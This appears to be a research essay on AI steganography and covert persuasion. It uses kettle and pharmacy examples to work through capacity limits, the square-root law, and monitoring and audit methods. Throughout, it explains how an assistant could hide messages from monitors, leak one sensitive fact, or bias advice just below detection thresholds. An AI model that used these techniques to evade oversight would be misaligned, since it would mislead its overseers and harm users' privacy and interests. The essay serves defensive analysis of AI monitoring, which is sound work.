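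A developer who wanted to hide messages could install a key. An outsider who can chat with the assistant might agree on a key with it during the conversation, if the assistant takes part. In some cases the sender needs no key. Suppose half of the customers have a certain illness, the assistant can see which ones, and it says "A is my pick" to them and "I'd go for A" to everyone else. Anyone who knows this convention can tell which customers are ill, but each wording appears half the time and in no particular order. Pandey and colleagues prove that no test on such messages does better than chance, even if the monitor knows the exact distribution of innocent messages, how common the illness is and which tricks to expect.

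A monitor with access to the customers' medical records would detect this immediately, because the wording would match the illness every time. If the sender also used fresh secret coin tosses, the records would not help her, because the wording would be unrelated to the illness for anyone without the key. So how much she gains from knowing what the assistant knows depends on whether the sender and receiver share a secret.

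The assumption that the monitor only reads is the one that most often fails in practice. It holds for an auditor reading saved conversations, but the company that runs a chatbot can also intervene. It could pose as the accomplice and see how the assistant responds, although Schroeder de Witt points out that agents able to authenticate each other would not be fooled. It could also change the replies before anyone receives them. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out suspicious strings of digits and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random, in case they carried a message.

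Hopper and colleagues also analyse wardens who can alter messages. A warden who can replace every text with a new, innocent one destroys any hidden message without detecting it. If the warden can make only limited changes, the message may survive, because the sender can build in enough repetition. Zamir's scheme is not very robust to edits, so having a second model paraphrase each reply would probably disrupt it.

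Pandey and colleagues propose a stricter remedy for agents that send each other routine decisions, such as which team should handle an incident. The system discards the sender's wording and passes on only the decision, in a standard form. In the case they analyse, the secret is a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the correct decision is. The number of bits leaked per message is then at most twice the rate of wrong decisions, even if sender and receiver share a key. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time could leak at most 0.02 bits per message. The guarantee requires each incident to have one correct destination. If a shop cut the kettle assistant's replies down to "A" or "B", the assistant could no longer hide a message in its wording, but both kettles would still be acceptable answers, so it could send a secret bit by choosing between them.

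## How much can be hidden, and why a few bits can still do harm

An operator who cannot detect hidden messages might settle for keeping them short. How much a sender can hide depends on how well it imitates a compliant agent. A perfect imitator can hide an amount proportional to the length of its text, while an imperfect one must hide a shrinking share as the traffic grows. Neither limit is a good guide to harm, because one well-chosen bit can matter more than a thousand others.

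### The randomness of the text is the ceiling

The receiver works out the message from the reply and the key. For any given key, different messages must therefore lead to different replies, so on average a reply cannot carry more bits than its own entropy. Under exact imitation, this is the entropy of a compliant agent's replies. Two equally likely wordings carry at most 1 bit. If a compliant agent uses one wording 90% of the time and the other 10%, the ceiling is

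0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

At 0.47 bits per reply, a sender could spread a message of up to about 470 bits across 1,000 replies, even though a single reply can't carry a fraction of a bit on its own.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, describe a method that nearly reaches this ceiling in text from language models. Sender and receiver start with the same list of about a million candidate messages. For each candidate, they use a shared key to draw a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the model's probabilities. The sender writes the token drawn for the true message, and the receiver crosses out every candidate that drew a different one. A token with a probability of one half eliminates about half of the list and conveys 1 bit, while a token with a probability of 90% eliminates about a tenth and conveys 0.15 bits.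 Sender and receiver then refill the list by adding a 0 and a 1 to the end of each surviving candidate, and repeat the process for the next token. At the end, 20 check bits derived from the key identify the real message among the survivors. The monitor sees nothing unusual because every token the sender writes is an ordinary draw from the model.

Pang and Bai measured the entropy of three models with about 7 billion parameters each, using everyday prompts and the models' unaltered probabilities.

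| Model | Entropy per token | Ceiling for a 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.62 bits | 310 bits |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.82 bits | 410 bits |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 bits | 780 bits |

Their method used 98% to 99% of the available capacity. A second method, in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), used about 100% on the older GPT-2. Even the lowest limit in the table is enough to hide five 16-digit card numbers in one reply of a few paragraphs.

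These three models are small and no longer new, and the ceiling depends heavily on the model, the task and the settings. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express entropy as the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. They find that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant cuts this number by a factor of two to five. On science and mathematics exam questions, with settings that favour likely words, the assistants they tested had 1.23 to 1.31 effective choices per token. That is 0.30 to 0.39 bits, or 150 to 195 bits in 500 tokens. Story writing leaves more room. In one series of models, training reduced the effective choices per token from 4.05 to 2.17, which still allows about 560 bits in 500 tokens. These figures don't scale directly to very long replies, because entropy usually falls as a text goes on.

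### Senders who cannot imitate exactly

Suppose an intruder can rewrite the assistant's finished replies but cannot run the model. As in the earlier example, a compliant agent says "I'd go for A" 60% of the time and "A is my pick" otherwise, but the intruder assumes the two are equally common. The key selects some of the replies, and in each of these he uses the wording that encodes his next bit under the secret-coin scheme. Each selected reply carries one bit, but only half of them say "I'd go for A".

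Hiding m bits in n replies lowers the expected count of "I'd go for A" by 0.1m. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.49√n. In 10,000 replies with nothing hidden, it would be 6,000, give or take 49. Hiding 100 bits lowers the expected count by 10, too few to notice against the chance variation, while hiding 5,000 bits lowers it by 500, which anyone counting would notice.

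Relative entropy shows that no cleverer test would change this pattern. It is zero when the two distributions match and never negative, so its graph against the size of the deviation is flat where the deviation is zero. Small deviations therefore produce evidence in proportion to their square. If the intruder hides m bits across n replies, each reply yields about 0.021(m/n)² nats of evidence, and all n together yield about 0.021m²/n. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most about 0.1m/√n. If he hides √n bits, the monitor's false alarm and miss rates therefore still sum to at least about 90%.

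The number of hidden bits is proportional to the number of replies he uses, while the evidence in each reply is proportional to the square of the share of replies he uses. If he spreads the same message over four times as many replies, each reply yields a sixteenth of the evidence, and the total falls to a quarter. With four times the traffic, he can therefore hide a message twice as long without giving the monitor any more evidence than before.

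This is the square-root law, and Ker (2010) gives a simple version in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* for a cover text of n independent symbols, where hiding m bits alters the frequencies in about m places. If m grows faster than √n, a monitor can eventually become as accurate as she likes just by counting symbols. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible test approaches guessing. Independent symbols are a poor model of text or pictures, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the proof to covers in which each symbol depends on the one before. Ker and three colleagues also tested real detectors on real hiding methods, and reported in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) that four detection methods all followed the law closely.

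Ker points out that the receiver needs a key to know where to look, and that the law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the message. If the key is shorter, the monitor can exploit the limited number of hiding places.

Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio, where the sender hides a faint signal in the noise that the warden's receiver picks up. Over n uses of the channel, the total noise power fluctuates by an amount proportional to √n, so the sender can add only about that much power in total without being detected. At such low power, the number of bits that get through is proportional to the total power, and so to √n. If the sender tries to send more, even with a longer key, then as n grows either the warden almost surely detects the signal or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. The total number of bits keeps growing with n, but the number per use falls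 towards zero.

### Reconciling the two results

The amount a sender can hide grows either in proportion to the traffic or roughly with its square root, depending on what the sender knows. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015), a sender with a complete statistical model of innocent text can hide on the order of n bits in n symbols, given a key of about that length. A sender without such a model can hide on the order of √n log n bits. The log n factor arises because text, unlike a radio signal, reaches the receiver undamaged, so the choice of which symbols to alter can also carry information.

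For the two kettle wordings, leaving out that extra factor, the gap looks like this:

| Replies | Ceiling under exact imitation | Intruder who assumes 50/50, with errors summing to about 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 bits | 10 bits |
| 10,000 | 9,700 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 970,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

A developer who controls how the software picks words is in the middle column. The intruder is in the right-hand column. A model that tries to hide messages only through its choice of words is probably there too, unless it can reproduce its own usual frequencies exactly. Pooling conversations helps an auditor against these senders.

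### When the square-root law fails

The intruder could hide more by first learning how often each wording normally appears. If he reads N innocent replies and counts the wordings, his estimate of the 60% will typically be off by about 0.49/√N. If he then alters n replies to match his estimate, the expected relative entropy is about n/(2N) nats. When he reads 25 innocent replies for every one he alters, the monitor's errors still sum to roughly 90%. That ratio does not change as the traffic grows, so the amount he can hide again grows in proportion to the traffic. Bash and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Craver and Yu that establishes this kind of exception to the law. The result does not carry over easily to radio, where the sender can only add to the noise and not replace it. A chatbot is in a stronger position because it writes the whole reply.

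Gaps in the monitor's knowledge can have the same effect. If the noise level fluctuates unpredictably, the warden has no steady baseline for comparison, and the sender can transmit at a constant rate. This holds even if the warden knows the range of the noise. A warden who doesn't know when a message might be sent has to search a longer record, which also lets the sender hide more. A constant rate may also be possible if the warden permits transmissions that carry information instead of expecting silence. This is always the case with an AI assistant, because its job is to produce informative output.

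In some cases, the sender can also hide nothing. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) shows this for noise spread evenly over a fixed range. Any signal added to such noise sometimes pushes the total outside the range, which the noise alone never does. A sender who occasionally uses a phrase that no compliant agent would use runs the same risk, because a single use proves that the sender is not compliant.

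In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) found that even a very well-informed radio monitor cannot stop the length of a hidden message from growing with √n. Their monitor has all the information that it is physically possible to obtain except the key, including the timing, the protocol and measurements of the channel. It subtracts its best estimate of all the public signals before looking for a hidden one. What remains is the noise in its receiver plus whatever it failed to subtract, and the length of the hidden message is proportional to the variance of that remainder. If the two parts have equal variance, even perfect subtraction would only halve the message.

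So better information helps this warden only by a constant factor. The proof requires the leftover noise to be Gaussian, with a variance she knows. If she stays uncertain about the variance no matter how long she listens, the amount the sender can hide may again grow linearly. Text is not Gaussian noise, so the result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, but it is a reason to doubt that background knowledge alone would stop a careful sender.

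### Reducing capacity as a defence

Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any covert channel that could not be closed. A chatbot's operator can do this by shortening replies or using settings that favour likely words, which lowers the entropy ceiling. Limiting each reply to "A" or "B" lowers it to one bit.

Adding noise works well against two parties who don't yet share a key, for instance because they are still trying to agree on one. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that the number of errors a warden must introduce to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. Spreading the message over a longer text therefore makes it more fragile, because the warden has to damage a smaller share of the text.

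Paraphrasing could disrupt a message hidden in the wording of a reply, but not one hidden in its meaning, because any faithful paraphrase of "I'd go for A" still recommends A. Schroeder de Witt cites earlier work that makes this point, and other work that found even simple paraphrasing made the agents' messages noticeably less useful. All these measures make replies less useful in some way, and an assistant whose replies carried no information would be no use to its customers. In practice, the operator has to accept that a small number of bits will leak.

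### Why a cap on bits does not cap harm

Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that even that small number of bits can be a serious problem when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what is worth sending. A limit on capacity restricts how many bits get through but not which ones. If leaking some short fact about the confidential data would do great damage, and both parties can see that it is the obvious thing to pass on, they need no bits to agree on the topic. They can use the whole channel for the answer, which takes only one bit if the question is yes-or-no.

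Game theorists use the term "Schelling points" for topics that both sides would pick without discussion. Good candidates include a diagnosis and whether a customer is likely to default on a loan.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three things is also true:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact.
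- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant can see the records of 1,000 customers, ten of whom have an illness they want to keep private. The assistant's developer wants to find out who those ten are. The pharmacy limits leaks to 10 bits in total, an average of one hundredth of a bit per customer.

A 10-bit cap is excellent protection against attacks that need many bits to do harm. If the developer wants card numbers, 10 bits will not reveal even one, since each takes about 50. A faulty program that leaked 10 arbitrary bits of the records would also do almost no damage, because the fragments would be meaningless.

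A strategic assistant could use the same 10 bits to name one of the ten customers, because 10 bits are enough to pick out one person in 1,000. Listing all ten would take about 78 bits. If one of the 1,000 is the mayor, the assistant needs only one bit to reveal whether the mayor is ill.

The second condition might protect the mayor if the developer received a "yes" without knowing the question. But a developer who planned the leak would have chosen the question in advance, and one who hadn't planned it could probably guess the question if they knew what the database contains.

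To meet the third condition, the pharmacy would have to keep the total leak across all its customers below the entropy of the answer about the mayor, which is about 0.08 bits if 1% of customers have the illness. Even then, the developer could learn something about the mayor, though not the full answer. Schroeder de Witt therefore concludes that when harm depends on a single fact, the capacity available for that fact has to be removed, not just reduced.

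One objection is that none of this requires an intelligent agent, since the owner of Lampson's service could have written a program to encode one damaging fact in the pence of the bill. This seems right, and it makes the problem broader than Schroeder de Witt's framing suggests, because any program with a malicious author counts as strategic for this purpose. He acknowledges that researchers who study information flow already measure leaks by their value to an attacker instead of counting bits. Unlike the billing program, learned agents might pick the damaging fact themselves, without anyone having specified it. The evidence for that is still indirect, because the studies he cites show language models reliably settling on the same conventions in coordination games, not jointly selecting the most damaging line in a medical record.

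Schroeder de Witt also argues that more capable agents make the problem worse, even though monitors become more capable too. A more capable monitor is better at reading messages, probing agents and cutting capacity, but agents can respond with obfuscation, authentication and a careful choice of what to send. This is less convincing than the main argument because it doesn't consider that a more capable monitor could also work out which facts are dangerous and keep them from the agent.

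He advises designing systems so that any communication that remains undetected cannot do unacceptable harm. For the pharmacy, the most reliable step is to withhold the diagnoses from the assistant, since it cannot leak information it never sees. If the assistant needs them to give safe advice, the pharmacy could instead make sure that the developer never sees the conversations, so that hidden messages cannot reach the developer.

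## How far an undetected agent can shift its users

The pharmacy's customers have no key to decode a message hidden in the assistant's wording, so they can react only to what they read. This limits how far a covert persuader can shift them without leaving evidence for a monitor, and the limit follows from a few standard inequalities.

### The limit for one customer

Take any reaction that one can score from 0 to 1, such as whether a customer buys kettle A or how confident they are that A boils faster. Let f(x) be the customer's average score after reading output x. Mood, income and earlier beliefs may affect the score, but they are the same whichever agent the customer talks to. If P is the baseline distribution and Q the persuader's, the persuader changes the average score by

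Σ f(x) [Q(x) − P(x)] ≤ TV(P, Q)

The sum is largest for a customer who scores 1 after every output that the persuader gives more often than a compliant agent would, and 0 after every other output. For that customer, it equals the total variation distance (TV). This upper bound is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing the outputs cannot make two agents easier to tell apart. Here, the processing is the customer reading the output and forming an opinion.

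The 55% kettle persuader has a TV of 0.05, so one conversation cannot raise anyone's chance of buying A by more than 5 percentage points. A customer who always buys the recommended kettle reaches this limit, going from 50% to 55%. A customer who follows the advice a fifth of the time, and otherwise picks at random, goes from 50% to 51%.

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, reason in the same way about the feeds that platforms choose for their users. A feed can affect decisions only through the content it shows, so an auditor can compare two feeds without seeing any users or knowing what they decide. The comparison uses a hypothetical "most gullible user", whose beliefs are the most easily swayed by content. Under the assumptions of their model, if this user would form nearly the same beliefs from either feed, so would every other user.

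The inequality also appears in research on training language models, where the score is a reward the developer wants to raise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that for a reward with a fixed range, the average gain over the original model is at most proportional to the square root of the relative entropy between the trained and original models, whatever the training method. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar limit.

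One of the methods Mroueh analyses would work well for covert persuasion. The agent drafts several replies, each just as a compliant agent would, and sends the one that scores highest for persuasiveness, so every reply it sends is one a compliant agent could have written. The TV is at most 0.25 with two drafts and about 0.70 with ten, so this agent could have a large effect on a customer. But a monitor who could score persuasiveness in the same way would catch it easily. With two drafts, 75% of the agent's replies would be more persuasive than a compliant agent's median reply, instead of 50%, and the monitor would need only about 38 conversations to reach 5% false alarms and 5% misses.

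### A published theorem, with the roles reversed

The closest published theorem on manipulation is about people who manipulate a government regulator. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that pays people to travel in less polluting ways. The regulator offers more to those who need more persuading and infers who they are from their past choices. A keen cyclist could therefore earn more by behaving like someone who prefers to drive.

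They prove that the cyclist's gain from better offers is at most R × TV, where R is the difference in value to the cyclist between the best and worst offers, and TV is the total variation distance between the offers that honest and dishonest behaviour would bring. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit of R√(D/2), where D is the relative entropy. The manipulator here is the user, not the system, but the regulator, like the kettle customers, reacts only to the behaviour it sees.

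The limit grows over time, in proportion to the square root of the number of choices the regulator sees. The proof holds even if each offer depends on everything that has happened so far. The limit grows in the same way for a returning customer. After 100 conversations with the 55% persuader, Pinsker's inequality allows a shift of up to 50 percentage points, and the exact limit is about 38. But a monitor who reads the same 100 conversations has all the evidence that the customer's reaction could provide.

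Araldo and colleagues also account for the loss from pretending, since the cyclist must sometimes drive when they would rather cycle. In simulations based on travel data from London, this loss exceeded the gain, so the cyclist did better by being honest. The limit on the gain still applies to the kettle persuader, but this result doesn't, because the persuader loses nothing by recommending one of two equally good kettles.

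### Why the limit does not apply to coded messages

An agent that imitates the baseline perfectly has a total variation distance (TV) of 0 from it, so it influences customers no more than a compliant agent does. It can still send coded messages, for example by using the two wordings whose meaning depends on a secret coin toss.

For an accomplice who knows the result of the coin flip, the total variation distance between the outputs for 0 and the outputs for 1 is 1, so the same inequality allows the accomplice's reaction to change completely. Over a million replies, the agent could send its accomplice a million bits without shifting its customers' reactions at all.

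### The limit for many customers

A real assistant talks to many people, and a monitor can pool their conversations. Suppose the persuader recommends A with probability ½ + ε. The relative entropy per conversation is

D = −½ ln(1 − 4ε²) ≈ 2ε²

Over n independent conversations, Pinsker's inequality then gives

TV ≤ √(n × 2ε² / 2) = ε√n

The persuader can keep the sum of the monitor's false alarm and miss rates at or above 90% by holding ε√n to 0.1. The expected number of extra recommendations for A, nε, is then 0.1√n, which is 10 in 10,000 conversations and 100 in a million. The exact figures are slightly higher, about 13 and 126, because Pinsker's inequality is not perfectly tight.

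Much larger biases are easy to catch by counting. In 10,000 conversations, a compliant agent recommends A 5,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so ten extra recommendations are too few to distinguish from chance. But suppose an agent adds 164 on average. A monitor that accuses any agent with more than 5,082 recommendations for A would miss this one about 5% of the time, and would wrongly accuse a compliant agent about 5% of the time.

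| Conversations | Extra recommendations for A that keep the errors at 90% or more | Persuader's share for A | Extra recommendations at which a count reaches 5% and 5% | Persuader's share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 51% | 16 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50.1% | 164 | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50.01% | 1,645 | 50.16% |

The total number of customers affected can grow while their share shrinks towards zero, as in the square-root law for hidden messages. Among a million customers, a persuader staying within the 90% limit can change the advice given to one in 10,000. Those 100 people hear A instead of B, but nobody could tell which customers they are.

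### Customers' reactions as evidence

If a persuader changes customers' reactions, a monitor can use those reactions as evidence against it. Suppose she ignores the text and accuses the assistant whenever a customer buys A. Her false alarm rate is the share of customers who would buy A after talking to a compliant agent, and her miss rate is the share who don't buy A after talking to the persuader. Random guessing would make the two rates sum to 100%, and this test lowers the sum by exactly the persuader's effect on purchases. If the persuader raises purchases by 5 percentage points, the rates sum to 95%. The test becomes more accurate as she pools more customers.

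When the text is computationally undetectable, the total variation distance over a long record can be close to 1, so the inequality barely limits influence. However, customers can't search through every possible key any more than a monitor can. If a program can simulate their reactions in feasible time, running it on each agent's replies and comparing the averages is a feasible test. No feasible test works on such text, so the average influence must then be negligible.

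People may be too complex to simulate, in which case the monitor can observe real customers. The cryptographers' definition covers only tests that a practical computer could run, so this step also assumes that a customer's reading involves nothing beyond feasible computation. It would be strange for this assumption to fail. If a persuader's text passed every feasible test but still reliably changed what shoppers bought, shoppers without a key would be responding to a difference that no practical computer could detect.

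Users' reactions are useful evidence even without any cryptography, because a monitor may not know which feature of the text to look for. If she can see that more people buy A, she doesn't need to know whether the assistant works through warmth, omissions or the order of its sentences. But reactions are noisy. If customers follow the advice only a fifth of the time, the 55% persuader raises A's share of purchases to 51%, which takes about 27,050 customers to detect, compared with about 1,080 conversations if she counts recommendations instead. She also has to measure the right reaction, because sales figures would not reveal that an assistant had made customers distrust kettle B's manufacturer if their purchases stayed the same.

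### What the monitor has to see

These limits are measured from the baseline, so a monitor who has the wrong baseline, or knows only a range of permitted ones, may miss much more than 100 extra recommendations in a million. She also has to know enough about each customer's situation. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) illustrates why with a used-car dealer.

In the paper's example, 30% of a dealer's cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The dealer promises to pass all the good cars and just enough bad ones that 60% of cars pass, half of them good. Buyers can check only the overall pass rate, so the dealer can fail every good car and pass bad ones instead. The pass rate stays at 60% and buyers keep buying, but every car they buy is bad. The total variation distance between honest and dishonest grading is 0 for the grades alone, but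 0.6 for the full records, which list each car's quality next to its grade.

The kettle assistant can make the same swap by recommending A to customers who take advice and B to customers who ignore it. If the two groups are equally large and those who ignore the advice choose at random, 75% of customers buy A. A monitor who cannot tell the groups apart could still detect the swap from the sales figures. The used-car buyers can't use sales figures this way because the number of sales doesn't change, so they would have to check the cars they bought.

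Whether an agent gains from such a swap depends on what it wants. The dealer profits because a good car is worth more to her than a bad one if she keeps it. Lin and Liu contrast her with a school that wants all its students to find jobs but cares most about the strong ones. The school would lose by passing weak students in place of strong ones, so an employer who sees only the overall distribution of grades can still trust them. A monitor who doesn't know what an agent wants cannot assume that its aims are like the school's.

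Pooling conversations matters even more than the table suggests. If 100 auditors each examine 10,000 of a million conversations and don't pool their results, the persuader can add 10 recommendations of A to each auditor's share. That makes 1,000 in total, instead of the 100 it could add if they pooled them. If monitors judge every conversation separately, the persuader can recommend A to 60% of customers, adding 100,000 recommendations, while the false-alarm and miss rates for each conversation still sum to 90%.

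*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) proposes an audit that can miss a bias when the sample is small. The auditor invents some users and asks the platform for two feeds for each, one filtered as usual and one drawn from a baseline, such as posts by the accounts the user follows. She then estimates what a reader would learn from each feed, and the platform fails if any pair differs too much. The paper illustrates this with two coins that the platform tosses ten times each. If one coin lands heads 50% of the time and the other 70%, the platform would usually pass, because ten tosses are too few to tell them apart. A bias of that size would be obvious in a few hundred tosses, so an auditor who suspects the same bias in every feed should pool the feeds.

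Even a large sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong period. Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, criticise earlier audits for testing feeds at a single moment, since a platform could comply then and not at other times. Their own audit follows feeds over time and allows each item to depend on the one before. The equivalent for an assistant is to sample its ordinary traffic without warning.

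### When a few customers matter most

Counting recommendations gives every customer equal weight, but an agent may value some customers more than others. Suppose that 200 of a million customers buy kettles for hotel chains, and the agent recommends A to all of them while treating everyone else fairly. Half of the 200 would have been recommended A anyway, so this adds only 100 recommendations of A. If these buyers arrive at random and the monitor cannot tell who they are, her error rates still sum to at least 90%, even though the most valuable customers get completely one-sided advice.

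If she could identify the hotel buyers, 200 recommendations of A in a row would be conclusive evidence of manipulation. If only one customer mattered, identifying that person would not be enough, because a compliant agent would also recommend A to them half of the time. Her false-alarm and miss rates would therefore sum to at least 50%. As with the mayor's diagnosis, an agent that needs to succeed only once leaves too little evidence for a statistical test.

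Cen and Shah judge an agent by its effect on the most easily influenced user. Huleihel and Refael object that this user may be more gullible than any real person, which would cause too many false alarms. Someone could also create fake accounts that appear even more gullible to distort the audit. Huleihel and Refael prefer to average the influence over many users. The average is less sensitive to unusual users, but it would pass the agent that steers 200 hotel buyers, because its average effect on a million customers is about one hundredth of a percentage point.

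The size of the harm can vary, as can the importance of the customer. The inequality limits a score between 0 and 1, so a limit on losses in pounds has to be multiplied by the largest possible loss. For example, a loan adviser may be allowed to recommend a risky product. A compliant adviser recommends it to one customer in 10,000, who loses £10,000, so the average loss is £1. A persuader that recommends it twice as often doubles the average loss, yet its total variation distance (TV) from the compliant adviser is only 0.0001 per conversation. Over 10,000 conversations, the monitor would expect to see two such cases instead of one, and her false-alarm and miss rates would sum to about 67%.

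Mroueh extends the analysis to rewards that have no maximum. If extreme scores are very rare under the original model, the square-root limit still holds, with the spread of the scores in place of their range. If extreme scores are more common, the gain can be larger for the same relative entropy. The limit is therefore reassuring for kettle recommendations, but much less so for advice in which rare outcomes account for most of the harm.

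### When the baseline is slanted

The limit applies to influence beyond the baseline, and a baseline can itself be slanted. If the monitor's comparison model already recommends kettle A to 60% of customers because reviewers happened to praise it, an agent that does the same has a TV of 0 but still sells more of that kettle than even-handed advice would.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If a user follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, their baseline feed will be full of those theories, so a filtered feed that is also full of them will pass the audit. They defend this baseline by saying that the user consented to it, and they recommend other rules alongside the audit. That defence is weaker for an AI assistant, because its customers never chose how often it should recommend each kettle. The audit also relies on the platform to supply the baseline, so an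 operator with a commercial interest in A could slant the reference model and then pass without falsifying any results.

### When a second system reads the message

A coded message cannot influence a customer who cannot read it, but another system might read it and act on the customer. Suppose the assistant's developer also runs the shop's pricing software, and the two systems share a key. The assistant hides one bit in each reply to indicate whether the customer lives alone, and the software charges customers who live alone a higher price. The replies still have exactly the baseline distribution, and the limit on influence still holds for them. To apply that limit to everything that affects the customer, the monitor would also have to compare the prices.

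Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose detecting such messages by their effect on the receiver. They argue that agents hide messages to achieve something, so the benefit should eventually show in what the receiver does. The auditor gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted agent of similar ability that has no key. The auditor then measures the steganographic gap, which is the difference in how much the text helps each of them with a task.

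In the pricing example, the task could be to guess whether a customer lives alone. If 30% do, either system can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "no". The assistant's reply raises the pricing software's accuracy to 100% and leaves the trusted system's at 70%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The auditor doesn't need to know the baseline distribution, and the method can work even on a perfectly hidden message.

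She needs to choose a task where the hidden message is useful. If she asked both systems to guess the customer's favourite colour, she would probably find no gap. The trusted system also has to be about as capable as the receiver, or the receiver might do better only because it reads more carefully. She also needs access to the receiver, which a monitor who sees only the assistant's replies lacks.

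## When the monitor does not know the permitted range or the user's situation

If the monitor knows that a compliant agent recommends kettle A exactly half the time, a persuader can hide only about 100 extra recommendations of A in a million conversations. Few roles are defined that precisely. A shop would more likely say that the two kettles are about equally good and accept any reasonable split. It might also not tell the monitor what each customer needed. Either gap in the monitor's knowledge gives a persuader far more room to hide extra recommendations than chance variation does.

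### An agent at the edge of the range

Suppose the shop allows an agent to recommend A to anywhere from 40% to 60% of customers. This is the permitted range, the set of all baseline distributions that the role allows. A persuader that recommends A to 60% of customers behaves exactly like a permitted agent, so the monitor can never catch it. In a million conversations, it recommends A 100,000 more times than an even-handed agent would, which is a thousand times what it could hide from a monitor that knows the baseline is 50%. A longer record only makes the monitor surer that the share is 60%, which the shop accepts. By contrast, about 25,900 conversations would be enough to catch an agent that recommends A to 61% of customers, with 5% false alarms and 5% misses.

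Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf set out the general rule in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026). They take a set of permitted distributions and a set of suspect ones, and judge a test by its worst false alarm rate over the first set and its worst miss rate over the second. The lowest sum of the two that any test can approach is

1 − (total variation distance between the two sets)

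Here the distance is the smallest gap between any mixture of members of one set and any mixture of members of the other. The persuader at 60% is in the permitted set, so the distance is 0 and the errors sum to at least 100%. Larsson and colleagues credit the original theorem, which Kraft published in 1955, to Lucien Le Cam, and extend it to sets that the original did not cover. The 1955 theorem is enough for chatbots because there are only finitely many possible replies of limited length.

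The mixtures matter because the monitor does not know which permitted agent she is facing. Suppose a shop lets an assistant recommend either kettle A or kettle B, as long as it sticks to one, and a suspect assistant tosses a coin for each customer. The monitor learns nothing from one recommendation, because a permitted assistant picked at random would also recommend A half the time. After ten recommendations she can almost always tell the two apart, because a coin very rarely gives ten identical results.

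A permitted range can also be much looser than a band of percentages. A role might require only that the average pushiness of an assistant's replies, scored from 0 to 1, not exceed 0.5. Countless patterns of replies meet this limit, but a monitor needs to know only the limit, not the patterns in detail. If she is looking for any agent with an average of at least 0.6, her best test is to accuse with a probability equal to the reply's score. After one reply, this gives an error sum of 90%, the same as for telling apart two coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time.

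Some audits already include a permitted range. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that sends each new prompt to a baseline model and to the model under suspicion, then scores both replies for some behaviour. The test tracks the evidence for a difference as a number that starts at 1 and grows when a small neural network can tell the two sets of scores apart. If the number reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the models differ, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The auditor also sets a tolerance for how large a difference is acceptable. In the long run the number grows only if the difference exceeds that tolerance, so a model just inside it passes however long the test runs.

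### What a narrower range costs

The shop could tighten its instructions. A persuader at the top of the range would then have less room:

| Accepted share for A | Extra recommendations of A in a million conversations |
|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 100,000 |
| 45% to 55% | 50,000 |
| 49% to 51% | 10,000 |
| 49.9% to 50.1% | 1,000 |
| Exactly 50% | about 100, hidden in chance variation |

This does no harm while both kettles suit everyone equally. But suppose A suits 58% of customers better, perhaps because they boil one cup at a time. An assistant that had to recommend A to only 50% of customers would give the worse kettle to 80,000 customers in a million. The shop could avoid this with a rule that depends on the customer, such as A for people who boil one cup, B for people who want a quiet kitchen and a coin toss for the rest. But to check that the assistant follows this rule, the monitor has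 to know which group each customer belongs to.

AI companies face the same choice on a larger scale, and some have chosen wide ranges. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that clear rules make violations easier to identify but can serve people badly in situations nobody foresaw. Judgment adapts better but is somewhat less predictable and harder for others to evaluate. They generally prefer judgment, and think rules are most justified where errors are severe. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, likewise asks models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Relying on judgment is probably better for users most of the time, but it leaves a monitor with fewer outputs that she can call violations.

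A rule about aims does not narrow the permitted range either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit rather than revenue. The kettle persuader would break that rule if it favoured A for a commission, but a monitor cannot work out from the rule how many recommendations of A to expect.

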